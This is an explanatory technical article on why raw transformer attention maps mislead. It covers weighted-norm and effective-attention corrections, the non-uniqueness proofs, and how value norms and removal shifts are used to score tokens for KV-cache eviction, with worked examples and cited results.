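# Norm-based and flow-based corrections to reading attention maps in transformers

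## What an attention map shows and what it leaves out

A transformer is a neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each position in the sequence. Positions exchange information through attention. To update the vector at one position, the network gives every position a non-negative attention weight and takes a weighted average of the positions' contents. An attention map is the table of all these weights for one input. The weights used to update one position sum to 1 and are easy to plot as a heatmap, so people often read the map as a chart of which words influence which.

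That reading fails in several ways, and researchers have proposed corrections since 2019. An attention map records only the attention weights, so norm-based corrections also measure the vectors that those weights multiply. Flow-based corrections trace attention back through the stack of layers to the input words. Both are necessary because of what a transformer layer does with an attention weight after computing it.

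### The parts of a layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The network stacks layers of identical design, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward network. The attention block runs several heads in parallel (eight in the paper's model), each with its own learned matrices.

Take one head and one position i, whose vector is x_i. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix to get a query, and multiplies every position's vector x_j by another matrix to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key is a single number, large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The head divides these numbers by the square root of the key's dimension d (64 in their model, so it divides by 8), which keeps them from growing too large. A softmax then exponentiates each number and divides it by the total:

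α_ij = softmax over j of ( q(x_i) · k(x_j) / √d )

These are the attention weights, and the map is complete at this point. Everything the head does afterwards goes unrecorded.

A third matrix turns each x_j into a value vector, the head averages the value vectors using the weights, and an output matrix maps the average back to the full width of the network. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that matrix multiplication is linear, so one can apply the output matrix to each value vector before averaging and get the same answer:

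head output at i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here W_V and b_V are the value matrix and its bias, W_O is the output matrix, and f(x) is the transformed vector. The query and key matrices determine the attention weights, while separate parameters, the value and output matrices, determine f. Setting a head's value matrix and bias to zero would therefore reduce its output to zero without changing its attention map for the same input vectors.

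The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads, and the residual connection adds the unchanged x_i to that sum. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the resulting vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts each component by learned amounts. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original model), applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. After a second residual connection and a second normalization, the output becomes the next layer's input.

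### BERT and its special tokens

Most work on reading attention maps concerns BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. The "base" version uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for every input.

BERT's main training task was filling in blanks. The training program picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaced 80 percent of those with a special token, [MASK], swapped 10 percent for random tokens and left 10 percent unchanged. BERT then had to predict the original tokens. In a side task, it predicted whether one stretch of text followed another in the original source. The input also includes two other special tokens, [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end of each stretch of text. Classification tasks use the final vector of [CLS]. Neither token represents a word, but both have positions, vectors and columns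 in the attention map like any other token.

BERT is an encoder, so each position can attend to positions on its left and right. GPT is a causal decoder. For each position, it sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero and leaves the map empty above the diagonal. The first position can attend only to itself, while every later position can attend to the first. Encoders don't have this asymmetry, so a finding about BERT's maps may not carry over to decoders.

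### What people read off the maps in 2019

Vaswani and colleagues had noted that many of their heads seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied such patterns systematically. They ran about 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and averaged the attention weights by type of token. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP], whereas an even spread over a 128-token passage would give its two [SEP] tokens 1/64. Early layers favoured [CLS], and deep layers favoured periods and commas. The team proposed that attention to [SEP] is a no-op, an operation that changes nothing.

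They also treated each head as a crude parser, taking the other word that received the most weight from a given word as its predicted grammatical partner. On Wall Street Journal text with hand-labelled grammar, one head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.0 percent for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another head in that layer linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3 percent accuracy, against 51.7 percent for the same baseline. Other relations showed almost no gain. For noun compounds, the best head scored 70.4 percent and the baseline 70.2. No head parsed well overall (34.5 percent against a baseline of 26.3). These accuracies measure where the largest weights fall, not whether the verb's information reaches the object through that head.

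*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) sorts BERT's attention maps into five recurring shapes, including vertical stripes that fall almost entirely on [CLS] and [SEP]. It estimates that at most 32 to 61 percent of the maps were irregular enough that they might contain linguistic information. Two of the 144 heads tracked links between a word for an event and the words for its participants.

Meanwhile, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain predictions at all, mostly in older networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read text word by word, with one attention layer before the output. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of word importance, and that very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste"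 and the substitute weights emphasized "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased items from the attention layers of text classifiers and reached a milder conclusion, that the weights predict importance, but noisily, and that gradient-based rankings often do better. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them, and that a second workable set of weights does not stop the first from being an explanation. They showed that learned weights carry information: on a diabetes-diagnosis task, a simple word-by-word model scored 0.753 (F1) with weights borrowed from the trained network and 0.404 with uniform ones. They did, however, find the evidence of weak correlation convincing. *The elephant in the interpretability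 room* (2020) asks both sides why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input tokens would use attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still considered the debate unlikely to end soon. Little of it transfers directly to transformers, which have hundreds of attention maps spread across many layers, with residual connections bypassing every one.

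### What the map omits

An attention map accurately records the proportions in which a head averages its transformed vectors, but not the vectors themselves. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a transformed vector of length 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 on one of length 4. The weighted vectors have lengths 0.3 and 0.8, so the second position contributes the longer vector even though its cell in the heatmap is paler. The length of the weighted vector, called the weighted norm, is the simplest of the corrections. Direction also matters, because two positions with equal weights and exactly opposite transformed vectors cancel. Together they add nothing to the sum, even if both of their cells are dark.

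The map also leaves out the residual connection, which carries a copy of x_i around attention. The diagonal shows only how much a position draws from itself through attention. This omission is large: Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, found that in BERT and its relative RoBERTa the residual connections pass on much larger vectors than the heads produce.

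A single head's map also leaves out the rest of its layer. In BERT-base, eleven other heads add their outputs to the same sum, and these may reinforce or counteract that head's output. Layer normalization then rescales the sum, and the feed-forward network, which has no attention map, transforms the result nonlinearly.

An attention heatmap labels its rows and columns with words. This is accurate in the first layer, where the vector at the position of "cat" encodes the token "cat" and its place in the sequence. By layer 8, seven layers have mixed information from other positions into that vector, but the label is still "cat". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) lists a dozen papers that interpret attention between such mixtures as attention between words, including papers by Vaswani et al., Devlin et al. and Clark et al. This interpretation may be harmless where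 a position's vector still mostly encodes its own word, but that has to be measured first.

### Three meanings of influence

Some of the disagreement over maps is about the word "influence", which covers at least three different quantities in this literature.

One sense of influence is an input position's share in a vector sum. An analyst writes the updated vector at a position as a sum with one term per input position and compares the lengths of the terms. Kobayashi and colleagues use influence in this sense in both papers. The terms add up exactly to the vector, apart from a constant bias, but their lengths do not add up to its length because terms can partly cancel. The measurement also does not cover later layers, which may use a large term heavily or ignore it.

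Sensitivity to small changes is a different quantity, measured by a derivative. Clark and colleagues computed how quickly BERT's training loss changes with each attention weight. Jain and Wallace computed how quickly a prediction changes with each input word while holding the attention weights fixed. Derivatives describe a network's behaviour only near the actual input, so a larger change can have a large effect even when the derivative is close to zero.

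The remaining sense is how much the prediction changes when a token is removed. In their leave-one-out test, Jain and Wallace deleted a word, ran the model again and took half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new output probabilities. Serrano and Smith removed items inside the network. They set an item's attention weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. The class rarely changed. In one of their model designs, across four datasets, between 84 and 90 percent of test documents kept their class both when the item with the highest weight was removed and when a random item was removed. Serrano and Smith suspected that this happened because several sentences in a document may each be enough to reveal its topic.

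Redundancy is also the easiest way to see how the three quantities can differ. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for a classifier to label the review negative. Both words may contribute long vectors. The classifier already assigns the negative label a probability close to 1, so small changes barely affect its output. Deleting either word alone also changes almost nothing, but deleting both reverses the label. Two people could therefore correctly report that "dreadful" has a large influence and that it has none, if they measured different quantities.

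Attention weights disagree substantially with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with gradients at about 0.37 and with leave-one-out scores at about 0.30. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average over the datasets, but were still far from interchangeable. Such disagreement extends well beyond attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide credit for a prediction among its inputs, cites a comparison of six such methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

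Sarpong and Commey trace many of these conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. In text, an experimenter can delete a word (which shifts every later word by one position), replace it with [MASK], or zero its attention weight in one layer (while traces of it remain in the neighbouring vectors). These procedures measure different things, so a low correlation between a corrected attention score and one removal test is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure the experimenter used.

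## Weighing attention by the length of the value vector

A head's output at position i is the sum Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), so the term α_ij f(x_j) is everything that position j adds to position i through that head. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of this term, the weighted norm, and called the approach norm-based analysis. The weighted norm equals the attention weight α_ij times ‖f(x_j)‖, the length of the transformed vector.

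Suppose a head distributes its weight over three tokens, and the vectors have only two components:

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Weighted vector | Weighted norm | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | (3, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | 63% |
| B | 0.1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) | 0.20 | 21% |
| C | 0.7 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.07, 0.14) | 0.16 | 16% |

In the heatmap, C would be by far the darkest cell. It has 70 percent of the weight but supplies only 16 percent of the total length, because its transformed vector is short.

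The length ‖f(x_j)‖ depends on the head and on position j, but not on the position being updated. For a single head, the corrected map is therefore the original map with each column multiplied by its own constant. The correction can change which token contributes most to a given position, but not which position receives the most from a given token.

### How much the lengths vary

The weighted norm adds information to the attention weight only if the transformed vectors differ in length. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues' study. For each head they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 0.22, so a transformed vector's length is typically within about 22 percent of the mean for its head. Lengths varied most in a layer 2 head, where they ranged from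 0.96 to 12.66, while another head in the same layer had a coefficient of only 0.12.

A spread of 22 percent is too small to reverse the order of two tokens whose weights differ tenfold, a difference that a softmax easily produces. The correction matters most where weight and length move in opposite directions, as at [SEP], where BERT tends to put large weights on short vectors.

Most of the variation arises inside the head. Layer normalization at the end of the previous layer leaves the incoming vectors with similar lengths (their coefficient of variation averages only 0.12). In every head the team sampled, the transformation f stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. The value matrix also compresses 768 numbers into 64, so most directions in a position's vector never reach the head's output. Two incoming vectors of equal length can therefore produce transformed vectors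 of very different lengths if they point in different directions.

Rarer words also tend to have longer transformed vectors. The team reconstructed BERT's training data to count words, ranked the vocabulary of about 30,000 entries by frequency, and averaged each token's attention weight and transformed vector length over all 144 heads. Spearman's correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's τ, was 0.75 between frequency rank and length, where rank 1 is the most common word, and 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. The team concluded that BERT reduces the influence of common, uninformative words by shortening their vectors rather than by lowering their attention weights.

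The second half of that conclusion depends partly on a few unusual tokens. The period, the comma, [SEP] and [CLS] are all among the 50 most frequent tokens and receive large attention weights. Without them, the correlation is 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. Rarer ordinary words therefore do receive somewhat more attention weight, although frequency is much more strongly correlated with length. The team's explanation, that common words help little in filling in blanks, is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it.

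Tokens with little attention weight can have very long value vectors in decoders too, as *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found in GPT-2. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2, which is twice as long as what a weight of 1 adds on a vector of length 1. *KVCompose* (2025) reports that value vector lengths differ by a factor of up to about 100 in more recent models.

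### Choices that change the answer

Two analysts can compute weighted norms for the same input and disagree, because they still have several choices to make.

An analyst first has to choose whether to measure individual heads or the whole layer. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so position j contributes Σ_h α^h_ij f^h(x_j) to position i, where h runs over the heads. The analyst can measure the length of this sum, or measure each head's vector and average the lengths. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged over heads when they compared types of token in BERT, but took the length of the sum when they extracted word alignments from a translation model. The two methods can give very different results. If one head contributes (1, 0) from a token and another contributes (−0.9, 0), the separate lengths total 1.9, while the sum has a length of 0.1. The length of the sum is the right measure for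 claims about what the layer takes from a token, while separate lengths suit claims about individual heads.

The value bias raises a less obvious problem. Multiplying out the definition of f gives

f(x) = x W_V W_O + b_V W_O

and the second part is the same for every token. Because the weights sum to 1, the head adds exactly b_V W_O to every position, however it distributes its attention. Yet this constant vector affects every length in the corrected map. Suppose that in the worked example the bias part is (0.1, 0.2). Token C then supplies nothing of its own, and its 16 percent share consists entirely of a vector that the head would have added anyway. The team leaves out a separate output bias, which the layer adds once after summing its heads, on the ground that a fixed vector has no bearing on how tokens interact. The same reasoning applies to b_V W_O, but their f includes it.

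A variant that needs less computation uses the length of the value vector before the output matrix is applied. The output matrix can lengthen some value vectors and shorten others, so this variant may rank tokens differently. Many recent methods still use it, since a decoder already keeps its value vectors in memory while it generates text.

### Long vectors that cancel

The most serious objection to weighted norms is that they ignore direction. For example, the weighted vectors (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0) have lengths 1 and 0.9, so each token appears to supply about half of the head's output, but the vectors nearly cancel and the output is (0.1, 0). The effect is milder in the worked example, where the three weighted norms add up to 0.96 but the output, (0.67, 0.34), has a length of 0.75.

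One remedy is to project each weighted vector onto the output, measuring how far it extends in the output's direction. The projections can be negative, and they add up exactly to the output's length. The cancelling pair scores +1 and −0.9, for a total of 0.1. In the worked example, the shares of A, B and C become 71, 12 and 17 percent, and C overtakes B because its vector is more closely aligned with the output. The drawback is that the shares become unstable when the output is short, reaching +1,000 and −900 percent for the cancelling pair. A vector at right angles to the output also scores zero, even though removing it would change the output's direction.

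An analyst who knows which direction in the output matters can project each term onto it instead. In a model that predicts the next word, that direction might be the difference between the vectors that the final step uses to score two candidate words, so that a positive projection favours one candidate and a negative projection favours the other. These projections add up over tokens and heads and stay stable when the output vector is short, but they depend heavily on the chosen direction. Along (0, 1) in the worked example, token A contributes nothing, B contributes 0.20 and C 0.14. The projections omit whatever a token adds in other directions, even if a later layer might convert it into a change in the prediction. ALTI, a method from 2022, measures how close each term is to the complete output, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a direction.

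Another reply is to ask what happens to the output when a token disappears. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the exact answer for a single head. Let p be the token's attention weight, v its value vector and a the head's average of all the value vectors. Dropping the token leaves a − pv. The remaining weights sum to 1 − p, so the softmax scales them up to sum to 1 again, and the new average is (a − pv)/(1 − p). Subtracting a gives the shift:

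p/(1 − p) · (a − v)

The effect of dropping a token depends on how far its vector lies from the average. Dropping a long vector that equals the average has no effect, while dropping a vector of length zero can have a large one. Token C has the smallest weighted norm, but dropping it has the largest effect. It raises the weights of A and B from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.67 and 0.33, and moves the output from (0.67, 0.34) to (2, 0.67), a shift of 1.37. Dropping A shifts the output by 0.59, and dropping B shifts it by 0.20.

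Both measurements are correct, but they describe different interventions. Setting a token's value vector to zero while keeping all the attention weights fixed removes exactly αf(x) from the head's output, and the weighted norm is the size of that change. Deleting the token and recomputing the softmax redistributes its weight to the other tokens, so a large weight matters even when the token's value vector is close to zero.

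Deleting several tokens at once can again cause cancellation, because their separate shifts can oppose each other. Finding the set of tokens whose joint removal changes the output least is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Zhang and colleagues therefore score tokens one at a time, and they checked how often the shifts could cancel completely. Complete cancellation is impossible if a single direction forms an acute angle with a − v for every low-weight token. Such a direction existed in 91 percent of the combinations of layer, head and query they examined in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and in 77 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen's first four layers, it existed in fewer than 10 percent.

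This condition rules out complete cancellation but allows a lot of partial cancellation, since the median value for Llama permits angles of up to 84 degrees. A direct check on small sets of tokens, where the team could try every combination, is more reassuring. Choosing tokens one at a time gave an error no more than 1.16 times the smallest possible in the median case. Both checks cover only tokens with low weights, so they don't show how often the heavily weighted tokens in an attention map cancel.

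### Use in current models

Researchers still use weighted norms to explain what models do. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) applies them to a model that predicts driving actions. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied them to French speech recognition. *Livre* and *livres* sound identical, and only a nearby word such as *le* or *les* settles the spelling, so the team had a firm expectation about which word should matter. On 1,000 recordings, they measured how much this cue word contributed to the ambiguous one. Raw attention weights were uniform and uninformative. Weighted norms identified the cue in the middle layers of a trained encoder, and largely agreed with value zeroing, a method that sets a word's value vectors to zero and measures the change in the layer's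 output. Some agreement was inevitable, because value zeroing removes the term whose length the weighted norm measures. Better support comes from a separate test, in which the encoder models became much less confident of the correct spelling when the team silenced the cue in the audio.

Memory management has become another large use. A decoder stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes up about 48 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens in Phi-3-mini, a small model whose parameters take up about 7 gigabytes. Eviction methods save memory by deleting the tokens that seem to matter least. They also provide a practical test of importance scores, since with a poor score they will delete tokens that the model needs.

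Early eviction methods scored a token by the total attention weight it received from later tokens. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) multiplied this score by the size of the token's value vector (the sum of its components' absolute values) and did better than weights alone on many of 16 long-text tasks, using LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026), in *DepthKV*, write the two scores for token j as Σ_i α_ij and ‖v_j‖ Σ_i α_ij. *AhaKV* (2025) squares the length and averages it over neighbouring tokens, because raw lengths fluctuate and would leave the model with broken fragments of text. *SelKV* (2026) combines weights and values in a contribution score, because a heavily attended token may have a value vector close to zero.

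Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, come closest to the original weighted norm. They include the output matrix and combine a token's weighted norms over the most recent queries by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With Llama-3.1-8B and an average of 128 tokens kept per head, their method scored 45.2 on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. SnapKV, which uses attention weights alone, scored 42.3, and the full cache scored 49.5. The value lengths may not explain all of the improvement over SnapKV, because the method also ranks tokens across all heads and layers together, whereas SnapKV ranks them within each head.

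*KVCompose* offers a cleaner comparison because it adds value lengths to an otherwise unchanged method. Qwen models improved modestly in some settings, but Llama-3.1 8B did clearly worse. The test used only a tenth of one synthetic benchmark, but it counts against the assumption that multiplying by length always improves a ranking. A possible reason, based on the formula for removal but not tested in *KVCompose*, is that the remaining weights readjust when eviction deletes a token. A token like C, with a heavy weight and a short vector, has a low weighted norm, so the method may delete the token whose removal shifts the output most.

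Newer methods score the shift itself. *CAOTE* (2025) ranks each token by how much the attention output changes on its removal, as do Zhang and colleagues. The latter team compared several methods on RULER, a synthetic benchmark, with inputs of 128,000 tokens and only 5 percent of the cache. Among them was CriticalKV, which rescales attention weights using information about the output. The average scores were:

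| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| SnapKV (weights alone) | 79.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| CriticalKV (rescaled weights) | 78.7 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| DropKV (shift on removal) | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

Rescaled weights performed about as well as plain ones, while scoring the shift recovered a large part of the loss. The improvement varied by task. On a task that requires finding a planted item among distractors, Mistral's score rose from 47.8 with SnapKV to 92.2, but on a question-answering task it rose by less than half a point. On LongBench, the new method beat its best competitor by less than one point for each model.

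The direction of value vectors also helps explain why deleting tokens with low attention weights can change the output so much. Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MomentKV*, kept 128 of 4,096 tokens in Llama-3-8B, choosing them by attention weight. On average, the deleted tokens held less than 8 percent of the weight, but losing them changed the attention output by more than 20 percent, and by more than 60 percent in some of the earliest layers. The average value vector of the deleted tokens was nearly at right angles to that of the retained tokens, so rescaling the retained tokens could not replace it. The angle explains only part of the error. If the two averages had equal lengths, losing 8 percent of the weight at right angles would change the output by about 12 percent, so differences in length must have added to the error.

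## Attention weights that cannot affect the output

Weighted norms take a head's attention weights as given and correct for the vectors they multiply. But a head can often produce the same output from very different weights. Suppose three tokens have transformed vectors that are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.0, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2.0. The middle token would be the darkest cell in a heatmap of the first set of weights and the palest in a heatmap of the second. The rest of the network receives the same number either way, so its prediction doesn't change.

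The middle token's weight could be anything from 0 to 1. Moving equal amounts of weight between each outer token and the middle one doesn't change the average, so (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) also output 2.0.

### The proof

Brunner and colleagues proved that, once the input is long enough, nearly every attention map could be replaced by a different one that gives the same output. Let A be the matrix of a head's attention weights, with one row for each position being updated, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors. The head's output is AT. BERT-base's value vectors contain only 64 numbers each, so T has rank at most 64.

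When the input has more than 64 tokens, some rows of T must be linear combinations of others. Some nonzero vector n, with one entry per token, therefore satisfies nT = 0, and adding n to any row of A leaves the output unchanged. The vectors that satisfy nT = 0 form the null space of T, which has at least d_s − 64 dimensions for an input of d_s tokens. With 512 tokens, a row of attention weights can vary in at least 448 of its 512 dimensions without affecting the output.

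The new attention weights must also sum to 1 and can't be negative. The sum stays at 1 if the entries of n add up to zero, as they do for (1, −2, 1) in the example. This condition adds one equation, which leaves at least d_s − 65 dimensions, so alternative weights are guaranteed to exist for sequences of 66 or more tokens. Softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so adding a small enough multiple of n keeps all the weights positive. Any smaller multiple also works, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

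The exception is a one-hot row, which puts all its weight on one token. The other weights are already zero and can't fall, so n can have only one negative entry, at the token that holds the weight, and such an n may not exist. In the example, (0, 1, 0) has alternatives but (1, 0, 0) has none, because every other mixture of 1, 2 and 3 averages more than 1. A softmax never reaches exactly zero, but when a row is very close to one-hot, its alternatives may all be nearly identical to it, however long the input.

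Moving the attention weights along a direction in the null space until one reaches zero removes that token without changing the head output. This step can be repeated while more than 65 tokens remain. So for an input of any length, some set of at most 65 tokens could have produced exactly the same head output. This is an instance of Carathéodory's theorem in geometry.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that lies in the null space. They project each row of A onto the null space, subtract the projection, and call the result effective attention. In the example, both rows of weights become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These weights still produce an output of 2.0, but they sum to 0.86.

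Of all the lists of numbers that produce the head's output, effective attention is the one with the smallest sum of squares. It can be written without the attention weights:

effective attention from i to j = o_i (TᵀT)⁺ f(x_j)ᵀ

Here o_i is the head's output at position i, and the raised plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix inverse that exists even when the ordinary one doesn't. The formula compares a token's transformed vector with the head's output, after shrinking the directions in which the input's transformed vectors are large. Effective attention is therefore more like a projection of each token onto the output than an attention weight. Two tokens with identical transformed vectors receive the same effective attention, even if the head gave one a weight of 0.5 and the other 0.01. This is reasonable because moving weight between them would not change the head's output.

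Some entries of effective attention can be negative. Brunner and colleagues suggested that the sign may carry useful information, but it is easy to misread. Suppose the transformed vectors are 3, 1 and −1 and the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The output is 1.6, and effective attention is (0.44, 0.15, −0.15). The third token lowered the output by 0.2, but its effective entry multiplied by its value is +0.15. The negative sign here means that the token's value opposes the output, not that the head subtracted the token.

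Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, objected that such numbers are hard to interpret and proposed a variant called efficient attention. It removes only those null-space directions whose entries add up to zero, so each row still sums to 1. In the first example, it turns both rows into (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The same output of 2.0 now has a raw map with the most weight on the middle token, an effective map with the most on the last, and an efficient map with equal weight on all three. They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but with values of 0, 1 and 10 and weights of (0.89, 0.10, 0.01), it is (0.54, 0.49, −0.03).

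Efficient attention does have one advantage over effective attention, which is that the value bias does not affect it. In the first example, adding 10 to every transformed vector only adds 10 to the output, whatever the weights. Efficient attention stays the same, but effective attention changes from (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) to (0.30, 0.33, 0.36). An analyst studying how a head distinguishes between tokens would therefore have to remove the bias before computing effective attention.

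### What the correction changes in BERT

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention on Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, which contain up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens the two were identical, with a Pearson correlation of 1. Above that, the correlation fell as inputs grew longer and the null space expanded. Averaged over the heads in each layer, effective attention was more even than raw attention, and the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared. Brunner and colleagues also examined one head in layer 4 on a passage about the children of soldiers. Its strongest effective weight away from the diagonal linked the verb "make" to the pronoun "them" 48 positions away, a link that was hard to see in the raw map. They warned against concluding much from a single example.

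Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, made a larger comparison using BERT-base trained on five language-understanding tasks. They computed effective attention with a singular value decomposition, which splits the value matrix into independent directions and identifies those that contribute nothing. Because this must be repeated for all 144 heads, they recommend using a sample of the data. An image classifier then sorted 1,000 standard and 1,000 effective attention maps by shape. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, switching to effective attention reduced the share of maps with purely vertical stripes from 31.8 to 13.0 percent and raised the share with blocks of attention within a sentence from 3.4 to 25.5 percent. On SST-2, where the model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative, the share of vertical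 maps fell only from 17.6 to 14.6 percent, and block maps became slightly rarer. The correction did not change the finding that training on a task alters the last two layers most.

The change in shapes is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier was trained on 400 hand-labelled raw maps, so it may misjudge effective maps, which can contain negative numbers. Brunner and colleagues counted 26 to 92 tokens, 58 on average, in MRPC's development examples. Raw and effective attention should be identical on many inputs of that length, so it is also puzzling that the mix of shapes changed greatly.

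Padding is a possible explanation. Software often fills short inputs up to a fixed length with dummy tokens, and a mask prevents the head from attending to them. Leaving their value vectors in the calculation enlarges the null space. Adding a dummy token with a value of 4 and a weight of zero to the first example changes effective attention to (0.07, 0.13, 0.20, 0.27). The dummy then receives the largest share, although its actual weight is zero. The same error could occur with the masked later positions in a causal decoder, so an analyst has to compute a separate null space for each row.

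Sun and Marasović illustrated their results with a head whose effective attention highlights every mention of "antibiotics" in a sentence. Part of this pattern may come from the calculation itself, because repeated mentions tend to have similar value vectors and effective attention tends to give similar vectors similar scores.

Effective attention removes only the part of the attention weights that has exactly zero effect on the output, and with 64 tokens or fewer there is usually no such part. If a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a transformed vector of length 0.01, the weighted norm is 0.007, but effective attention remains 0.7 as long as the transformed vectors are linearly independent. If the length were exactly zero, effective attention would drop to zero. A measure of influence should not jump this much over a negligible difference in length. Weighted norms don't have this problem, and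 they differ from raw weights at every input length.

### Which alternatives a head could compute

The proof starts from the head's output and works back to the weights that could have produced it. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues objected in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) that a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys, which limits the possible weights. Before the softmax, the scores form a matrix with one row per query and one column per key. If each query and key contains 64 numbers, this matrix has rank at most 64. On this view, an alternative set of weights counts only if the head could obtain it from such a matrix.

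They tested this on a one-layer classifier of film reviews. For each review in a sample of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, they generated 1,000 random sets of alternative weights that satisfied all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. They then took logarithms to recover the scores behind each set. Every set required a score matrix of full rank, which the head could not produce. They concluded that weights become more identifiable, meaning easier to determine uniquely from the output, as keys get smaller.

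However, random sampling can't show that reachable alternatives don't exist. Matrices of limited rank are so rare among all matrices that a random draw will practically never hit one, even if infinitely many would work. A rough count of unknowns is more informative. For 128 tokens and keys of 64 numbers, the queries and keys provide about 12,200 independent numbers that affect the weights, while keeping the head's output fixed imposes 128 × 64 = 8,192 equations. There are more unknowns than equations, so reachable alternatives should normally exist. With keys of 8 numbers, there are only about 2,000 unknowns, so alternatives should normally disappear. The count supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' claim about small keys, but it also suggests that the weights of a standard head are normally not unique, and they still consider such weights prone to non-uniqueness.

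Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed using either smaller keys or wider value vectors. On the film reviews, reducing keys from 64 numbers to 2 raised accuracy from 80.3 to 88.8 percent. Widening the value vectors to 512 numbers while keeping keys at 64 gave 87.7 percent. The wider vectors were meant to make weights unique for inputs of up to 512 tokens, but in the trained model the null space reappeared at around 380 tokens. The researchers suggest that in longer texts some tokens' vectors become combinations of others. All of these models had a single layer and were trained only to classify text, so the results don't show that a large language model would work with such small keys.

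### Whether non-uniqueness matters

A trained network computes only one set of weights for each input, so one can reply that other weights are irrelevant. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that attention weights should not be detached from the network that produces them. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives the reply some support. It shows how to recover the attention weights exactly from outputs alone when a layer has one head and a value matrix of full rank, though BERT's layers meet neither condition. The experimenter first finds the value matrix by feeding in single tokens, whose attention weight must be 1, and then solves for the weights on a longer input. This input has one more token than the vectors have components, which is the greatest length at which the weights can still be unique. The logarithms of these weights give the combined query and key matrix, which determines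 the weights on every other input. The head's behaviour on other texts can therefore determine the weights for a long text even when the output for that text does not.

Naim and Asher argue that non-uniqueness still matters for explanation. They say an explanation of a prediction should support the claim that different weights would have led to a different prediction, but the proof shows that some changes to the weights leave the prediction the same. They make an exception for redundant texts, where any one of several clues would be enough.

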